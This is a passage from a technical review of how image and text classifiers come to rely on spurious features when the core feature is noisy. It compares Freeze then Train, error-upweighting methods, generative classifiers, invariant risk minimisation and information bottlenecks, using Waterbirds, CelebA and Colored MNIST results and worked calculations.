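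Flipping labels also leaves the pictures as clear as before, so a mislabeled duck still has a visible bill. A second kind of noise obscures the feature itself, as when reeds hide most of the bill of a correctly labeled duck. This may harm the representation less, because a network could learn the bill from the clear photographs and use it whenever it is visible. But it may also be harder to undo, since retraining can't recover detail that the picture never contained. Ye and colleagues say their theorems extend to core features that are themselves noisy signs of the label, but none of these experiments tests that case. The more recent experiments by Hill and colleagues and by Tsoy and Konstantinov didn't vary core noise either.

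### Freeze then Train

Ye and colleagues' remedy is to protect part of the representation from the labels. Labels push a network towards whichever feature has less noise, so features learned without labels may keep a core feature that ERM would weaken. Their algorithm, Freeze then Train, works as follows:

1. Start from a pre-trained network and compute its features for the training images.
2. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the features vary most without using the labels. Keep enough directions to fill a fraction $p$ of the final representation, and freeze them.
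3. Take a second copy of the pre-trained network to supply the rest of the representation. Train this copy and a joint last layer with ERM, leaving the frozen part alone.
4. In deployment, retrain the last layer on the combined features.

In the linear model, the deployment error then approaches the best possible value for almost any combination of noise levels, if the frozen part has enough directions to cover the core feature. This happens because the two parts mix the core and spurious inputs in different proportions. In the earlier example with a core variance of 0.4, ERM gives a mixture of 0.2 core and 0.8 spurious, and principal component analysis gives about 1 core to 1.28 spurious. Subtracting 2.4 times the ERM mixture from 1.5 times the principal component mixture leaves almost pure core input.

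The table shows accuracy on the worse group in Waterbirds, in percent, after retraining the last layer. Freeze then Train uses $p = 0.25$.

| Core noise | Pre-trained features only | ERM | Freeze then Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2 | 95.0 | 94.5 |
| 2% | 92.9 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| 4% | 92.6 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| 6% | 93.0 | 90.8 | 92.8 |
| 8% | 92.7 | 88.5 | 92.7 |
| 10% | 93.1 | 87.6 | 92.4 |

Freeze then Train does half a point worse than ERM when there is no core noise and almost five points better when there is a lot. But from 6% noise upwards it does no better than the pre-trained features alone, so its advantage over ERM there comes from limiting the damage that training does to those features. Its main advantage is that one setting works tolerably well at every noise level, so a developer can use it without knowing how noisy the core feature is. Freezing half the features instead of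 a quarter worked slightly better on average.

On Dominoes, Freeze then Train averaged 78.1% accuracy on the worse group across the 25 settings, 4.1 points more than ERM, and its largest gain was 9 points. On CelebA the average gain was only 0.3 points. The method also depends heavily on how the network is initialised, since principal component analysis of a randomly initialised network is useless. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may do no better than ERM if no unsupervised method can find the core feature.

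### Why upweighting mistakes fails when labels are noisy

Many methods for reducing reliance on spurious features look for minority examples among a model's mistakes. In *Just Train Twice* (2021), the second network trains on many extra copies of the examples the first one got wrong. The related method CVaR-DRO concentrates on the share of examples with the highest loss. If a network classifies birds by the background, its mistakes will mostly be ducks on lawns, and giving those examples extra weight pushes the next network towards using the bird itself.

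Mislabelled examples also produce high losses. At 10% core noise in the Waterbirds experiment, every image whose label disagrees with its background is mislabelled. The first network therefore makes mistakes only on mislabelled images, whether it classifies images by background or by bird. In either case, the second network gets many extra copies of mislabelled images and none of the genuine minority.

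At 10% core noise on Waterbirds, accuracy on the worse group after last-layer retraining was correspondingly poor, at 78.6% for Just Train Twice and 77.8% for CVaR-DRO, compared with 87.6% for ERM. With no added noise, the first two methods had reached 93.3% and 94.3%. On CelebA at 10% noise, Just Train Twice fell to 80.5% and CVaR-DRO to 91.1%, while ERM had 92.4%.

At 6%, 8% and 10% noise, CVaR-DRO scored 77.8% both on average and on the worse group. A classifier that always answered "landbird" would get the same score, because landbirds make up 77.8% of the Waterbirds test images on each background. CVaR-DRO's representation had apparently become useless for telling landbirds from waterbirds.

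Noise may not be the only cause of such a complete collapse. Ye and colleagues took the settings for both methods from earlier work on data without added noise, and on Waterbirds these included a penalty on large weights a thousand times stronger than the one for ERM. Different settings might have worked better. As *Just Train Twice* points out, the method becomes ERM when the extra weight is set to 1, so with a large enough validation set it should do at least as well as ERM. But this holds only if the validation labels are reliable enough to show when the extra weight does harm.

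Experiments in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) also support the explanation. On synthetic data with label noise, Just Train Twice gave extra weight mainly to the mislabelled points, which the model then memorised through its noise coordinates. The paper's alternative gives extra weight only to groups that a simple rule can pick out, such as landbirds on water. No simple rule picks out labels flipped at random. With label noise, the alternative clearly outperformed Just Train Twice on both Waterbirds and CelebA.

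*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) describes a conflict between methods for noisy labels and methods for spurious correlations. The former favour low-loss examples, because their labels are probably correct, while the latter favour high-loss examples, because the shortcut probably fails on them. Loss alone can't distinguish a duck on a lawn from a partridge mislabelled as a duck, because both can have a high loss.

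*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) weights held-out examples using a small target set with correct class and group labels. Even with 40% of the held-out labels flipped, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and nearly all the mislabelled minority examples received a weight close to zero.

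## Classifiers that favour consistent features

Retraining the last layer and upweighting mistakes both try to correct a network that has already learned to favour the background. Another option is to change what the network learns to predict. Nearly all the classifiers described so far are discriminative, meaning that they model $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier models $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the input given the label, and gets from there to the label by Bayes' rule:

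$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}.$$

It compares how likely this picture would be among pictures of waterbirds with how likely it would be among pictures of landbirds.

A discriminative network gains little from learning about birds' bills if it can already classify most training images by whether they show water. A generative model has to account for the whole image, including the bird. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak propose that this makes generative classifiers less prone to shortcuts. They also think that such classifiers favour the features that agree most consistently with the label. If so, noise in the core feature should reduce the generative classifiers' advantage, and it does in the simplest experiment.

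### A Gaussian test

The data come from the simplified Waterbirds model with $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.15$, so the core feature alone is enough to identify almost every label. The spurious feature is $+B$ or $-B$ instead of $+1$ or $-1$, and another 1,024 coordinates contain only noise, with variance 0.36.

The discriminative method is logistic regression without a penalty on the weights, which tends towards the max-margin classifier on data like these. The generative method is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). It models each class as a Gaussian with its own mean, $\mu_{+1}$ or $\mu_{-1}$, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that the two classes share. For balanced classes it predicts the sign of a linear function with weights

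$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+1} - \mu_{-1}).$$

Both methods therefore give linear rules and differ only in how they find the weights.

LDA and logistic regression had about the same accuracy on the training distribution, but LDA did much better on the minority groups, where it was almost as accurate as on the majority groups. With as few as 16 training examples, the ratio of LDA's spurious weight to its core weight was close to zero. Logistic regression kept a substantial spurious weight until it had thousands of examples. It also put more weight on the noise coordinates, which it can use to memorise individual examples, and reached good average accuracy only by relying on the spurious feature.

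Li, Kumar and Pathak then raised $\sigma$ to 0.6 and changed nothing else. The core feature was still right 95% of the time, more often than the spurious one, but LDA now did worse than logistic regression both on the training distribution and out of distribution.

An older result helps to explain the reversal. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, a generative method that treats the features as independent within each class. Logistic regression has the lower error when data is plentiful, but naive Bayes can approach its own, higher error limit with much less data. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) extends the comparison to many classes, where the number of examples needed to approach the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of features for naive Bayes and in proportion to the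 number of features for logistic regression. If LDA behaves similarly, approaching its limit quickly is an advantage only when that limit is a low error, and noise in the core features raises it.

### Why core noise reverses the result

One can work out LDA's limit directly, though the following calculation isn't in the paper. With unlimited data, the features are uncorrelated within each class, so each one gets a weight proportional to its class mean divided by its variance. For the core feature this is $1/\sigma^2$. Take $B = 1$. The spurious feature then has mean $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ and variance $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, and the ratio of the weights is

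$$\frac{w_{\text{spu}}}{w_{\text{core}}} = \frac{0.8/0.36}{1/\sigma^2} \approx 2.22\,\sigma^2.$$

The ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight rises from 0.05 when $\sigma = 0.15$ to 0.8 when $\sigma = 0.6$, because the core weight falls by a factor of 16 while the spurious weight stays the same.

With unlimited data, logistic regression instead reaches the Bayes-optimal rule, because the true log-odds are linear in these two features. The ratio for this rule is about $1.10\,\sigma^2$.

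| $\sigma$ | Weight ratio, LDA | Weight ratio, Bayes-optimal | Minority error, LDA | Minority error, Bayes-optimal | Average error, LDA | Average error, Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.4% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 37% | 16% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 2.22 | 1.10 | 89% | 54% | 8.9% | 7.0% |

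LDA's ratio is about twice the optimal one at every level of core noise because LDA treats the spurious feature, which has only two values, as Gaussian. Under a Gaussian with mean $\pm 0.8$ and variance 0.36, a spurious value of $+1$ is about 85 times as likely in one class as in the other, compared with 9 times in the data. LDA therefore overestimates the evidence from the spurious feature. Sanghavi (2025) warns in the lecture slides *Generative Models for Classification* that LDA may do badly when the data are far from Gaussian. When the core feature is nearly noiseless, its evidence is so strong that the overestimate does no harm.

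The calculation also defines "consistent" more exactly. LDA's reliance on a feature depends on the feature's variance relative to its mean, which isn't the same as its predictivity. LDA gets half of the minority wrong once $\sigma$ reaches about 0.67, even though the core feature alone is then right 93% of the time and the spurious feature only 90%.

Squared loss gives the same ratio for a core feature with variance $\sigma^2$, because for two balanced classes LDA and a least-squares fit to the labels choose weights in the same direction. Least squares is a discriminative method, so the Gaussian test partly compares two ways to fit a linear rule. It is therefore weaker evidence about generative models in general than it first seems.

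An estimate of $\Sigma$ from 16 examples has no inverse, so the formula doesn't describe LDA at that sample size. An implementation must use a substitute for the inverse, and the choice of substitute affects the weights.

### The phase diagrams

Li, Kumar and Pathak tested how far the result depends on the settings by training both methods on 32 examples in 1,024 dimensions with different values of the spurious scale $B$ and the noise variance. For each combination, they recorded which method did better on the training distribution and which did better out of distribution. They plotted these results in a separate map for each of several values of $\sigma$, and call the maps generalisation phase diagrams.

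When the noise variance is high, LDA does better than logistic regression both on the training distribution and out of distribution, because logistic regression overfits through the noise coordinates. Logistic regression does better on both when the variance is low, since small noise values add little to the margin and so don't pull the max-margin solution away from the real features. At intermediate variances and suitable values of $B$, logistic regression does better on the training distribution and LDA does better out of distribution. The noise then allows some overfitting, but the spurious feature is strong enough to keep logistic regression's average accuracy high. LDA rarely does better on the training distribution while doing worse out of distribution. As $\sigma$ increases from one diagram to the next, LDA uses the spurious and noise features more.

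When the spurious scale $B$ is larger, the max-margin classifier can use the shortcut with a smaller weight on the spurious feature. With unlimited data, LDA's predictions don't depend on $B$, because its weight on the spurious feature shrinks in proportion as $B$ grows. This fits the expectation in the paper that generative classifiers do comparatively better as shortcuts get stronger.

The paper also assigns real datasets to these regions according to which classifier did better on them. Waterbirds falls in the region where the generative classifier does better on both counts, and CelebA in the mixed region. Nobody has measured $B$ or the noise variance for photographs, so the diagrams can't yet predict which method will suit a new dataset.

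### Five benchmarks

Li, Kumar and Pathak classify images with diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from pictures. They add noise to an image many times, use the model to estimate that noise under each possible label, and choose the label with the smallest average error. They classify text with an autoregressive model, which predicts each word or word fragment from the ones before it. Every training text begins with a special marker for its class, and they assign a new text to the class whose marker makes the text most probable.

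The experiments used Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments, Camelyon17 and FMoW. In Camelyon17, the tissue slides in the test set come from a hospital that isn't in the training data. FMoW is a set of satellite images with shifts across regions and years. Every classifier was trained from scratch and tuned without group labels. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Shifted" means accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon17, worst-region accuracy on the shifted test set for FMoW, and worst-group accuracy for the other three datasets. The middle column gives the best shifted result among ERM and three methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts, one of which was Just Train Twice.

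| Dataset | ERM, training distribution | ERM, shifted | Best discriminative, shifted | Generative, training distribution | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

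The generative classifier had the best accuracy under shift on all five datasets, but the margins varied a lot. On CelebA it beat simple class balancing by half a point. On CivilComments it gained 8 points over ERM on the worst group but lost almost 11 on the training distribution, which makes it a poor choice if new comments are expected to resemble the training data.

The gain on Waterbirds is large partly because the comparison excluded ImageNet weights and a held-out set with balanced groups. The last-layer retraining of Kirichenko and colleagues did even better on this dataset when it used both, but scored 31.6% with neither.

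A higher worst-group score can also mean that a classifier is better overall. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative models had higher ordinary and shifted accuracy, but in a plot of shifted against ordinary accuracy they fell on the same line as the discriminative models. On CelebA and CivilComments they were above the line, so they did better under the shift than a discriminative model with the same ordinary accuracy would. Camelyon17 may show the same pattern, but its results were noisy. The stronger evidence that generative models use shortcuts differently therefore comes from CelebA and CivilComments, where the gains were smaller.

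### Testing other explanations

The proposed mechanism is that a generative model keeps learning from majority examples after a discriminative model has stopped. Li, Kumar and Pathak checked this on CivilComments by tracking the size of the gradient from each example. In the discriminative model, the gradients from majority examples soon vanished, while those from minority examples started high and then decayed. In the generative model, both stayed similar in size and rose slightly during training. This fits the proposed mechanism but doesn't show what the model was learning from those gradients. A generative model can always learn something more that makes a text more probable, and much of it may have nothing to do with toxicity.

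Modelling the input might also help simply by teaching a network better features. One experiment tested this by moving the class marker from the beginning of each text to the end, so that the network learned to predict the text without knowing the class, and then to predict the class from the text. Worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% when the same network learned only to predict the class and 61.4% with the marker at the beginning. Modelling the text evidently helped only when the network did so separately for each class.

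Size doesn't seem to explain the difference either. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest image classifier had 26 million, but larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon17 and only slightly better on FMoW. On CivilComments, the generative model was smaller than the discriminative one. Making the generative models bigger helped on FMoW and CivilComments, but on Camelyon17 one model did clearly better at the new hospital than another 5.5 times its size.

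The diffusion models had one advantage over networks trained from scratch, because they worked on images compressed by an encoder trained on other data. Replacing this encoder with a simple linear compression, fitted to each dataset separately, improved results on two of three datasets, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. That is still far above ERM's 32.2%, but the encoder apparently accounted for over a third of the original gain over ERM.

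### Later tests

Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, repeated part of the comparison using transformers of similar size for every method. They also tried a new kind of generative classifier, which cuts an image into small pieces and predicts them one at a time in a random order, then averages the result over 20 orders. With a single order, the prediction tends to depend on a few local details. The table gives shifted accuracy in percent for their smaller models. The $\sigma$-stitch baseline is one of the margin-control losses of Puli and colleagues.

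| Dataset | ERM | $\sigma$-stitch | Diffusion | Autoregressive, random orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 58.1 | 66.7 | 58.6 | 78.3 |
| CelebA | 34.2 | 46.1 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| FMoW | 13.7 | not tested | 28.1 | 27.6 |

Generative classifiers kept their advantage on CelebA and FMoW. On Camelyon17, the diffusion classifier was 99% accurate on the training hospitals. At the new hospital, it did no better than ERM, and the larger version did slightly worse. So a generative objective alone doesn't protect against shortcuts, and the model's design also matters.

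Results on ImageNet are more mixed. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) built an autoregressive classifier that works from coarse to fine detail. It was not clearly more robust on most shifted versions of ImageNet, while a diffusion classifier did well on sketches. They suggest that the diffusion classifier's robustness comes from learning to remove noise rather than from the generative objective. However, Sudakov and colleagues' random-order model beat a diffusion model of the same size on sketches even when trained without added noise, which counts against this explanation.

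In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a diffusion classifier lost an average of 10.6 points of accuracy when generated images became snowy or cartoon-like, while two discriminative networks lost 7 and 5 points. These tests change the weather or style of an image but don't break a known correlation, so they provide less evidence about spurious features than CelebA does.

Results on text raise a similar doubt about noisy inputs. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of transformer from scratch on nine datasets. Their large generative models did better than a discriminative one when training data were scarce, much as Ng and Jordan's work would suggest. But with full training sets, the large autoregressive classifier lost a tenth of its performance when 38% of the words were deleted, while the discriminative model didn't lose that much until 51% were deleted.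 The experiments didn't test changes in a spurious correlation.

The amount of computation required is a practical obstacle, as Li, Kumar and Pathak acknowledge. Their diffusion classifier runs the network 200 times to choose between two classes, and more times when there are more classes. On a 100-class task, Chen and colleagues put a diffusion classifier's computation per image at about 100,000 times that of a ResNet50. Their own method needs 89 times less, but still over a thousand times as much as the ResNet50. It is also unclear how to combine generative classifiers with some standard training techniques, such as blending pairs of images.

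### Whether the core feature is the most consistent one

The case for generative classifiers depends on the assumption that the core feature is the one that agrees with the label most consistently. Li, Kumar and Pathak treat this as true by definition. It doesn't follow from the stability definition, because a feature's relation to the label can be stable but weak. In Colored MNIST, a classifier that favours consistent features would rely on colour rather than shape.

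Even a perfect generative model wouldn't solve this problem. Bayes' rule would turn its exact $p(x \mid y)$ into the true $p(y \mid x)$, giving the Bayes-optimal classifier, which still relies on spurious features when core features are noisy. Generative training can therefore reduce the reliance caused by limited data, large margins or the order of learning. But it can't remove the reliance caused by missing information unless the model happens to underweight the spurious evidence, and LDA overweights it.

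Diffusion models learn spurious correlations from their training data, and *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) proposes a way to correct them by fine-tuning. Such correlations may also weaken during training. On CelebA, Li, Kumar and Pathak generated a blond person from the same starting noise at several points in training, and the picture gradually turned into a man, which suggests that the model came to link hair colour less closely with gender.

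The main benchmarks can't settle this question because in at least two of them, Waterbirds and CelebA, the core feature is more consistent than the spurious one. A more demanding test would use Ye and colleagues' Dominoes images with 10% core noise and 5% spurious noise, where the spurious feature (the digit) agrees with the label more often than the core feature (the car or truck) does.

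## What core noise costs when the correlation changes

A classifier that follows the most consistent feature in its training data does well for as long as that feature stays consistent. If a spurious feature is the more consistent one, the loss depends on how often it still agrees with the label in deployment. Let $q$ now stand for that rate of agreement. Majority examples then make up a share $q$ of the deployment data. If each group looks the same as it did in training, the error is

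$$q \times \text{majority error} + (1-q) \times \text{minority error}.$$

### Error at different rates of agreement

The table applies this formula to the best rule for the Gaussian model with a training agreement of 0.9. The figures are calculated from the model, not taken from a published experiment. The last column gives the agreement below which a classifier that uses only the core feature does better.

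| $\sigma$ | Core-only error, any $q$ | Error at $q=0.9$ | $q=0.7$ | $q=0.5$ | $q=0.1$ | Break-even $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 6.7% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 7.0% | 17.4% | 27.9% | 48.7% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 30.9% | 9.9% | 28.9% | 47.9% | 86.0% | 0.68 |

The break-even point changes little as $\sigma$ increases from 0.5 to 2. With an almost noiseless core feature, the rule makes about three times ($\sqrt{0.9/0.1} = 3$) as many errors as the core-only classifier on minority examples and a third as many on majority examples, so the break-even point is 0.75. With a very noisy core feature, the rule follows the spurious attribute and is right at rate $q$, so the break-even point is the core feature's predictivity, which is 0.69 at $\sigma = 2$. The break-even point approaches 0.5 only when the core feature is close to useless.

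Core noise has little effect on how far the correlation can weaken before relying on the spurious attribute does harm, but it has a large effect on how much that reliance helps or harms. If the agreement stays at 0.9, relying on the attribute lowers error by about 1, 9 and 21 percentage points at the three noise levels. If the agreement falls to 0.1, the same reliance raises error by about 4, 33 and 55 points.

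For each $\sigma$, the error is linear in $q$, and its slope is the minority error minus the majority error. In this model, that difference is exactly the share of inputs whose predicted class changes when the spurious attribute flips, which was 7%, 52% and 95% at the three noise levels. Reliance is therefore the rate at which the error rises as the agreement falls.

### Unavoidable error and added error

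At $\sigma = 1$ and an agreement of 0.1, about 16 points of the 49% error come from noise in the core feature, and no core-only classifier can avoid them. The other 33 points come from relying on the spurious attribute. Removing that reliance eliminates only those 33 points, while a clearer view of the birds would reduce both parts of the error.

For squared error, the identity in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* separates the error due to reliance on the spurious feature from the rest, as long as that feature adds no information in deployment once the core feature is known. In the Gaussian model, this condition holds only at $q = 0.5$. At $q = 0.1$, the spurious feature is informative again, but in the opposite direction.

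Averaging a model $h$ over the spurious feature gives $\bar h$, which isn't necessarily the best core-only model, because training may have given the core feature too little weight. If $c$ is the best prediction from the core feature in deployment, one can split the error further:

$$\mathbb{E}[(h-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(y-c)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(\bar h-c)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(h-\bar h)^2].$$

The regression example of Arjovsky and colleagues, in which the target is a cause plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, shows how the three terms grow. Suppose the cause has variance 1, and the effect keeps its variance in deployment but becomes unrelated to everything else. The terms for the predictor that is best in training are as follows.

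| $\sigma^2$ | Error in training | Error in deployment | Unavoidable | From underweighting the cause | From relying on the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 20.7 | 10.0 | 0.83 | 9.92 |

The training error never exceeds 1, however noisy the link between cause and target is, because the effect makes up for the noise. A developer who looked only at the training distribution would see the error rise modestly, from 0.50 to 0.91, while the deployment error rose tenfold.

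*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* shows a similar trade-off in a practical task, predicting which of two search algorithms will do better on an optimisation problem using measurements of the problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, so stretching the scale of the scores without changing their order can't affect the outcome. But it changes 23 of the 59 measurements. A model that used all 59 had an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.85 on ordinary test problems and 0.23 on stretched ones. A model that used only the 36 unaffected measurements scored 0.45 on both.

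Discarding the 23 measurements therefore hurt on ordinary problems and helped on stretched ones. Computing all the measurements from ranks instead of raw scores worked better than discarding the 23, with an $R^2$ of 0.66 on both kinds of problem, presumably because it kept more of the information that the algorithms use. The error identity doesn't apply exactly here, because the 23 measurements also carry some information that stays valid after stretching. The evidence also comes from only 24 benchmark functions, and the gap between 0.23 and 0.45 could disappear with a different set.

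### When in-distribution accuracy stops predicting OOD accuracy

Across many datasets, models that are more accurate on the training distribution also tend to be more accurate out of distribution, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". If this pattern always held, developers could choose the model with the best ordinary test accuracy and not worry about distribution shift.

In the Gaussian model, whether classifiers keep the same accuracy ranking when the agreement changes depends on how they differ. Suppose three classifiers receive the core feature with different precision, so that $\sigma$ is 2, 1 and 0.5, and each uses its optimal rule for a training agreement of 0.9. Their accuracies are 90%, 93% and 99% in training conditions and 14%, 51% and 93% at an agreement of 0.1, so the ranking is the same. Now suppose that $\sigma$ is 1 for all three, but they give the spurious attribute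 none, half and all of its optimal weight. Their accuracies are 84%, 91% and 93% in training conditions and 84%, 70% and 51% at an agreement of 0.1, so the ranking is reversed.

In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) tested 42 pre-trained image networks on pictures in which random noise covered everything except the core regions. Networks with the same accuracy on clean pictures differed widely in accuracy on the noisy ones.

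Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, study another way for the pattern to break, which is memorising wrong labels. Their theorem is about a linear classifier with weights $\hat w$. Some inputs are signal features, which are enough to classify every example correctly. The rest are nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. In deployment, a random shift $\delta$ changes only the nuisance features. Let $k$ be the number of nuisance features with a nonzero weight. The theorem has three conditions on the classifier:

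- Each of these $k$ weights has a size between $\tau$ and $M$.
- The average shift pushes against the weights, with a strength of at least $\gamma$ per unit of weight.
- No example has an output above $\tau\gamma k$, so the shift is large enough to overturn any positive prediction.

If $C$ is the largest output and the shifts are independent with a spread of at most $s$, the probability that the shift overturns a given positive prediction is at least

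$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - C/k)^2}{2s^2M^2}\right).$$

The danger comes from many small effects adding up. If 100 nuisance features each have a weight of 0.1 and shift by an average of 0.25 against the sign of that weight, together they lower the output by 2.5. This is enough to flip every positive prediction whose output was below 2.5. The random variation largely averages out across the 100 features, so the result is nearly certain if $s$ is small.

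Label noise creates such weights because a classifier can memorise flipped labels only through the nuisance features. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for the smallest-norm solution in a linear regression with one signal feature. They also ran simulations with 299 nuisance features and 20% of the labels flipped. Larger training sets raised accuracy on the training distribution but lowered it out of distribution, because there were more flipped labels to memorise. With no flipped labels, both accuracies rose as the training set grew. Stronger regularisation helped, but at every strength larger noisy datasets still gave worse out-of-distribution accuracy.

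These simulations are close to a worst case because the shift for each trained classifier was chosen separately to oppose the sign of each of its nuisance weights. When the angle between the average shift and the direction most harmful to the classifier exceeded about 45 degrees, the relation between the two accuracies became more positive.

The experiments on images don't tailor the shift to the classifier. On a version of Colored MNIST, Sanyal and colleagues trained networks of different widths until they fitted every label. The two accuracies rose together when few labels were flipped and moved in opposite directions when many were. The team also trained about 400 networks on satellite images from FMoW, selected so that 90% of the training images had a label associated with their region. The relation between the two accuracies depended on the training labels and on whether the networks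 memorised them:

| Training data | Networks fit every label | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise and spurious correlation | yes | negative |
| Label noise and spurious correlation | no | positive but weaker |
| Spurious correlation only | yes | positive |
| Label noise only | yes | close to zero |

In this experiment, the relation was negative only when label noise, a spurious correlation and memorisation were all present. The label noise probability was also very high, at 0.5. If the flips were unrelated to region, the best predictor would have ignored region, so memorisation would better explain the failure. The relation stayed positive with early stopping, narrower networks or stronger regularisation, which supports this explanation.

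### Invariant risk minimisation

If accuracy on the training distribution can mislead, a training method needs some other sign that a feature is spurious. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues designed Colored MNIST to test, looks for it in differences between training environments. It splits a model into a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ that uses the representation, and requires the same classifier to be the best one in every environment:

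$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. In the regression example, the best predictor from both variables gives the effect a weight of 0.91 in an environment where $\sigma^2$ is 10 and 0.95 in one where it is 20, so no single predictor of this kind is best in both. If the model uses only the cause, the best weight is 1 everywhere.

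The exact problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains another optimisation. The practical version fixes the classifier at $w = 1$, so that $\Phi$ is the whole model, and adds a penalty:

$$\sum_e \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big).$$

The gradient measures whether scaling all the outputs up or down would lower an environment's loss. If it would, the model is underconfident or overconfident in that environment.

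This penalty can detect the difference between Colored MNIST's two training environments. When shape and colour point to different labels, colour is right 57% of the time in the first environment and 75% of the time in the second. Shape alone is right 75% of the time in both. A model that uses colour therefore can't have the right confidence in both environments. Only the confidence needs to differ, because following the colour produces the fewest errors in each. A version of the constraint that counted only errors would allow the model to use colour.

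IRM scored 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% in the test environment, compared with 87.4% and 17.1% for ERM. The 25% label noise limits any shape-based rule to 75%. In the test environment, IRM fell about 8 points short of that limit and ERM about 58. (A classifier that always predicted the opposite of what the colour indicates would score 90% there, but nothing in the training data supports such a rule.) IRM's accuracy in the training environments was more than 16 points below ERM's, so anyone who selected models by that measure would have rejected IRM.

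IRM also needs enough training environments. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance in the training environments carries over to new ones, but the number of environments they require grows with the number of input dimensions. In *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe how, if there are fewer environments than spurious features, some combination of the spurious features can look invariant in training, and IRM will keep it.

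### Why invariance can fail when the core feature is fully informative

IRM works on Colored MNIST because the core feature there is only partially informative, and colour adds a different amount of information in each environment. Ahuja and colleagues show that if the core feature is fully informative, the invariance condition may fail to exclude the spurious feature.

Their simplest example is the four-point dataset, with a rate of agreement that varies between environments. Any linear classifier whose core weight is larger than its spurious weight labels all four points correctly, so it is optimal in every environment and meets the condition. Adding more environments doesn't help, because each contains the same four points in different proportions.

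This reliance causes errors only if the features change in size. For example, with a core weight of 1 and a spurious weight of 0.8, doubling the spurious feature makes every minority prediction wrong. Ahuja and colleagues prove a general version for linear classification with fully informative core features that separate the classes with a gap. ERM and IRM both succeed if every combination of core and spurious values in deployment also occurs in training, and both can fail if the spurious values go beyond their training range. If the core values may also go beyond their training range, no algorithm can guarantee success.

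Their remedy is an information bottleneck, which favours the classifier whose output carries the least information about the input. In the four-point example, a classifier that ignores the spurious feature has two possible outputs, while one that uses both features has four. In practice, the method penalises the variance of the output. The table shows test accuracy in percent on two versions of Colored MNIST, one where colour follows the flipped labels and one where no labels are flipped.

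| Method | Colour follows flipped labels (partially informative) | No flips (fully informative) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 16.8 | 60.3 |
| IRM | 67.0 | 61.5 |
| ERM with bottleneck | 50.2 | 71.8 |
| IRM with bottleneck | 67.7 | 71.8 |

IRM improved greatly on ERM in the first version but hardly at all in the second, as the theory predicts. The bottleneck helped ERM greatly in the second version, but in the first it only raised accuracy from 16.8% to 50.2%, which is no better than guessing between two classes. Combining IRM with the bottleneck worked in both versions, which is useful because a developer often doesn't know which kind of core feature a dataset has. But on a dataset of coloured backgrounds built from COCO photographs, the combination scored 25.1%, compared with 31.7% for ERM with the bottleneck.

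Core noise therefore has one advantage for a developer with several training environments. When the spurious feature helps predict labels that the core feature leaves uncertain, its contribution varies between environments, and IRM can detect that variation. This variation may be absent if the core feature already determines every label.

### Whether to keep or remove the spurious feature

Removing a spurious feature may be a mistake even if a developer can identify it. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, list noisy core features as an already known reason that removal lowers accuracy. Removal also lowers accuracy in the Gaussian model if the correlation holds.

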